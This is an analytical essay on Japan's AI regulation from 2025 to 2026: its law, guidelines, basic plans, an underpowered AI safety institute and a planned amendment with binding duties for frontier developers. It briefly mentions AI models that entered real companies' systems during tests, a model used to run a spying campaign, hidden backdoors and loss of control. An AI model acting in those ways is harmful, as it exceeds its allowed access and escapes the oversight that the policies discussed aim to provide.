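Under Article 16, the government studies trends in AI and cases in which AI has harmed citizens' rights. It can then give companies guidance and advice, or "take other necessary measures". This works reasonably well for a deepfake or a privacy scandal, where there is a victim and a record of what happened. It works less well for frontier risk, because officials would want to learn about a dangerous ability before anyone had used it, and they rely on developers to volunteer that information.

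The law's link to the Hiroshima AI Process is indirect. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow "the purport of the international norms" but does not name any. Article 17 requires the government to take an active part in creating such norms.

In early 2024 the Japanese government signalled a preference for strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, at about the time a ruling-party team outlined its bill for developers of advanced AI. The government then moved away from binding duties while it was recruiting members for the Friends Group. This weakens the case that concern about frontier risk drove both policies, but it is consistent with an interest in light, compatible rules.

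### Where Japanese rules cite the Hiroshima code

The government adopted the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) under Article 13 on 19 December 2025. The guideline calls for voluntary efforts by everyone from AI developers to ordinary citizens. The headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, chose not to set a single standard for what counts as appropriate.

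The guideline cites the Hiroshima code in a footnote as an example of the international norms that businesses should draw on. Another footnote recommends that companies combine their own tests with independent external ones, much as action 1 of the code does. On safety, the guideline asks companies to deal with cyberattacks, fraud, false outputs, bias and disinformation, but it leaves out the more alarming risks listed in the code, such as biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

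Four days later the cabinet approved the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), which sets out what ministries should do under the law. Its goal is to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The cabinet replaced it within seven months with *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which keeps that goal but has far more on frontier AI.

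| Text | What it takes from the Hiroshima AI Process | Severe risks it names |
|---|---|---|
| AI Promotion Act, June 2025 | A general reference to international norms | None |
| Guideline, December 2025 | The code as an example of a norm, and the Reporting Framework as a possible tool | Cyberattacks |
| First basic plan, December 2025 | Promotion of the process and use of the Friends Group | Cyberattacks |
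| Second basic plan, July 2026 | Promotion of the process and use of the Friends Group | Autonomous cyberattacks, and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons |

Neither plan mentions the code or the Reporting Framework. Both list their specific measures on the process under cooperation with South-East Asia and other developing countries, and their measures against dangerous uses of AI under a separate heading. The government therefore seems to treat the process mainly as diplomacy in its planning.

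### Whether the state rewards or uses the reports

None of these texts requires a company to report to the OECD. The guideline comes closest, suggesting in a footnote that companies could manage AI risks by using the Reporting Framework with ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard. It adds that disclosing such work should "enhance corporate value and secure competitive advantage", though any reward would have to come from customers and investors.

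The government could offer its own rewards for reporting. It provides a generative AI service called Gennai to 180,000 of its employees, subsidises smaller firms that adopt AI, and promises in the guideline to give developers opportunities through public procurement. Neither the guideline nor the plans require an OECD report for a contract or subsidy, or give bidders credit for having one. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that Friends Group governments use reports in these ways, and Japan, which leads the group, would be the obvious country to start. A ministry could ask each large bidder for a link to its current report.

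There is also little sign that officials use what companies write. In the second plan, the government wants to pool information on AI incidents and evaluations from ministries, companies and "international frameworks". That could include the OECD reports, as Habuka had suggested, but the plan does not mention them. In the guideline, the headquarters counts the first 24 reports as part of Japan's achievement in leading the process but does not use their contents.

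### An institute that could not test models

Japan opened its AI safety institute in February 2024. In its July 2026 overview, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes itself as a product of the Hiroshima AI Process. 内閣府's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Cabinet Office planning paper of 7 April, instead traces the institute to Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023 and an instruction from Kishida the next month. Both accounts fit the dates, but the British summit seems to have been the more direct cause, since the United Kingdom and the United States were setting up similar bodies at the time.

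The institute is part of a government technology agency and answers to a council of 12 ministries and agencies. Its director is also an executive at an insurance group. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* explains that the institute is not a regulator and cannot issue fines or approvals. The table compares it with its British and American counterparts. The figures come from the Cabinet Office's paper, except the one for American staff, which is the institute's own more recent estimate.

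| | Japan | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, some of them shared with other bodies | About 200, including 90 specialists | About 60 |
| Money | 380 million yen in the 2024 supplementary budget | £100 million at the start, or about 20 billion yen | $10 million in 2024, or about 1.5 billion yen |
| Access to frontier models | An agreement with Anthropic to share methods and information | Privileged access to leading models | Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to test models before release |

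The Cabinet Office acknowledged that the institute lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and that it did not examine models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. A lack of staff and money had limited it to producing guides for companies. The tools and datasets that carried its name came largely from a research institute and from contractors such as NEC.

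The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) gives a more favourable account. The institute released a free evaluation tool in September 2025, joined a red-teaming contest in Singapore, and took part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, including one on how models perform in different languages. It also published guides to red-teaming, data quality, incident response and the job of a chief AI officer. The guides could help an ordinary company, and a joint test gives staff useful practice. But the report describes no test of whether a named frontier model could help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack. The institute admits that civil service pay makes recruitment hard and that its many layers of governance slow it down.

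Its agreement with Anthropic dates from 29 October 2025, when the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Takaichi. The published terms cover sharing evaluation methods, developing benchmarks and exchanging views on the future of AI, but not access to models before release. According to the Cabinet Office, Takaichi thanked Amodei for the cooperation on safety and said she hoped Anthropic would invest more in Japan, for example in a development centre.

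### Plans for a stronger institute

In December 2025 Takaichi ordered ministers to expand the institute towards 200 people, the size of its British counterpart. A committee of her party wanted developers around the world to ask the institute to test frontier models before release. The government also gave it 8.8 billion yen (around $57 million) in that year's supplementary budget, more than 20 times what it had received in the previous one. That was much more than it needed to keep publishing guides, which suggests that the government was interested in more than appearances.

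However, the plans mix work on frontier risk with other work. The 8.8 billion yen also covers checks on Japanese-language output and research on robots that work beside people. For frontier models, it pays for studies towards a dedicated test facility. In spring 2026 the Cabinet Office was asking ministries to lend the institute 13 officials. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as healthcare and finance, and three on security. Under the roadmap, the institute should grow to 60 people within a year and 100 by fiscal 2028, and evaluate risks including chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement.

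The Cabinet Office also proposed a new statement of purpose for the institute, which would have the knowledge needed for trustworthy AI and so make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The statement lists three missions under this purpose, and the third is preventing threats to national security. A testing body can promote the use of AI as well as protect security, since a hospital, for example, is more likely to buy a system that a competent tester has checked. But the two aims could conflict if the institute found a serious danger in a model that Japanese companies were eager to use.

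The industry ministry planned to spend 1.23 trillion yen on chips and AI in fiscal 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Japan to boost spending on semiconductors and AI*. The institute's 8.8 billion yen is about 0.7% of that, although the two sums come from different budgets and chip factories are expensive. A closer comparison is the 387.3 billion yen for building AI models for robots and other machines, which is still 44 times the institute's amount. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so the ratio alone does not show neglect. The British figure is a better comparison, and Japan's enlarged budget is less than half of it.

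Takaichi's reasons for the larger spending are mainly about national strength. "AI will dictate our national power," she told ministers that December, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025), and she called for a "counteroffensive". Japan still makes limited use of the technology. Only 8.9% of health, care and welfare providers and 12.4% of logistics and transport firms used generative AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

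### Tokyo's response to the models of 2026

Cyberattacks were already a concern in April 2026. The Cabinet Office's paper summarised Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-backed group using Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign with little human help. The release of Claude Mythos made the concern more urgent, and by July the government was treating frontier AI as a national security problem.

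In the second basic plan, the government promised to use frontier AI to look for flaws in critical government systems. It also adopted Project YATA-Shield, a cybersecurity package that includes warnings to operators of critical infrastructure and early measures in finance. The safety institute was to assess models' cyber abilities and evaluate frontier AI that might threaten national security. The plan also called for a review of the AI Promotion Act, which had been in full effect for less than a year.

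This was partly a response to danger and partly a bid for access. Japan wanted the models that worried it because they could find its weaknesses before an attacker did. It had also recently seen that access could disappear, when the US government's order of June 2026 cut foreign users off from Anthropic's most advanced models. In the plan, the government says it wants to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company".

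In November, Japan announced a further $63 million for a cybersecurity package with a team that uses AI to test systems for vulnerabilities, according to *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026). It also planned to ask American AI companies for early access to data on software flaws, according to *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* (iTnews).

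Japan also used the G7. At the digital ministers' meeting of 20 October, Fujii called for the Hiroshima AI Process to respond to new risks. 春夏冬 reported that one option there was a new high-level group of specialists on frontier AI. But Japan carried out the practical measures through ministries, the safety institute and direct contact with developers and foreign agencies. That was sensible, since an annual questionnaire is too slow for urgent problems.

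### From advice to orders

The review of the law moved quickly. On 22 October a new government council on AI and digital reform put it on a list of five topics, which also included contracts made by AI agents. According to 春夏冬, the council was also asking companies which regulations got in their way, and it left the details of stronger AI governance until after the New Year.

A Cabinet Office working group had drafted a proposal by 11 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures and report to the government. Officials could then recommend changes and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties. A week later the group said it meant high-performance systems that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive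 terrorism. Overseas companies would also have to comply, 日本時事新聞 reported.

By 29 November the government had settled the outline of the amendment. To address threats including loss of control, it would require developers and operators of high-performance AI to put safeguards in place and report serious incidents, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a Kyodo report.

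The penalties in the working group's version apply only when a company fails to make a required report or defies an order. If a developer released a model without testing whether it could help someone make a nerve agent, the government could not punish it for that failure alone. Officials would first have to discover the failure, order the developer to run the test, and be refused. This gives a cooperative company time to correct a mistake, but it works only if officials can recognise a dangerous model, and for that they would depend on the safety institute.

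The duty to report incidents might cover cases like those in the summer, when AI models entered real companies' systems during tests, if Japan defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. The press accounts link the amendment to cyberattacks and loss of control in general, not to those events.

Even as an outline, this is the strongest action Japan has taken on frontier risk. It covers the dangers the G7 listed in 2023 and would, for the first time, let the government compel a developer to act. It also goes further than anything Japan is known to have requested for the Reporting Framework.

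### The case for light rules

In its AI Guidelines for Business, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications defends the government's earlier approach by arguing that legislation takes too long to keep up with AI and that rules with detailed obligations "might inhibit innovations". It therefore prefers to set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. Existing laws still apply when AI is used, including the privacy act's rules on handling personal data and the criminal ban on breaking into computer networks.

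This is a good argument for most uses of AI. A detailed rule written for chatbots in 2023 would have been a poor fit for the AI agents of 2026. The speed of the government's revisions also supports its case. It replaced its basic plan in under seven months and outlined binding duties within 15 months of the law taking full effect. A more elaborate law might have been harder to change.

Critics of voluntary rules, such as CAIDP, answer that such rules leave people without clear legal protection. Frontier risk poses a more specific problem, because existing law mostly deals with harm after it has happened, and with the person who caused it. Prosecuting someone who released a pathogen would not help people already infected, and the developer whose model helped that person might have broken no law. The working group had a similar worry and wanted the government to be able to act against companies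 that refuse to discuss a problem, according to IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), also based on Kyodo.

The ministry also conflates whether a rule is binding with how detailed it is. The November outline would require safety measures but let the government specify them later, which keeps much of the flexibility the ministry wanted. Japan could have passed a short law imposing that kind of duty in 2025.

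### A country with few frontier developers

The 2025 law is weaker evidence of indifference to frontier risk than a similar law would be in the United States. Japan had very few frontier AI developers, so a strict law would mostly have bound foreign companies. Preferred Networks and NTT train their own models, but the models that alarmed the Japanese government in 2026 were American. The nearest Japanese equivalent was Fugu, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI launched that June and presented as a match for Anthropic's restricted systems, according to *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026).

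The same fact makes the proposed amendment harder to interpret. Few Japanese companies would have to pay for compliance, so the government risks less opposition at home than a country with a large frontier industry would. It does risk friction with American developers, because it is preparing to give them orders while asking them for early warnings about software flaws and seeking their models for its own defence. The amendment may also irritate Washington. In mid-November, the government had still not settled how to cover American developers. If Japan keeps them within the law despite objections, accepting that friction will be evidence of its commitment. If it exempts them, the law will apply to very few companies.

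The safety institute is a fairer way to judge what Japan did before 2026. A country without its own frontier developers can still hire model evaluators and buy access to most models once they are on sale. Japan was promoting a code under which companies should test for biological and cyber dangers, yet two years after opening its institute it still could not run such tests itself.
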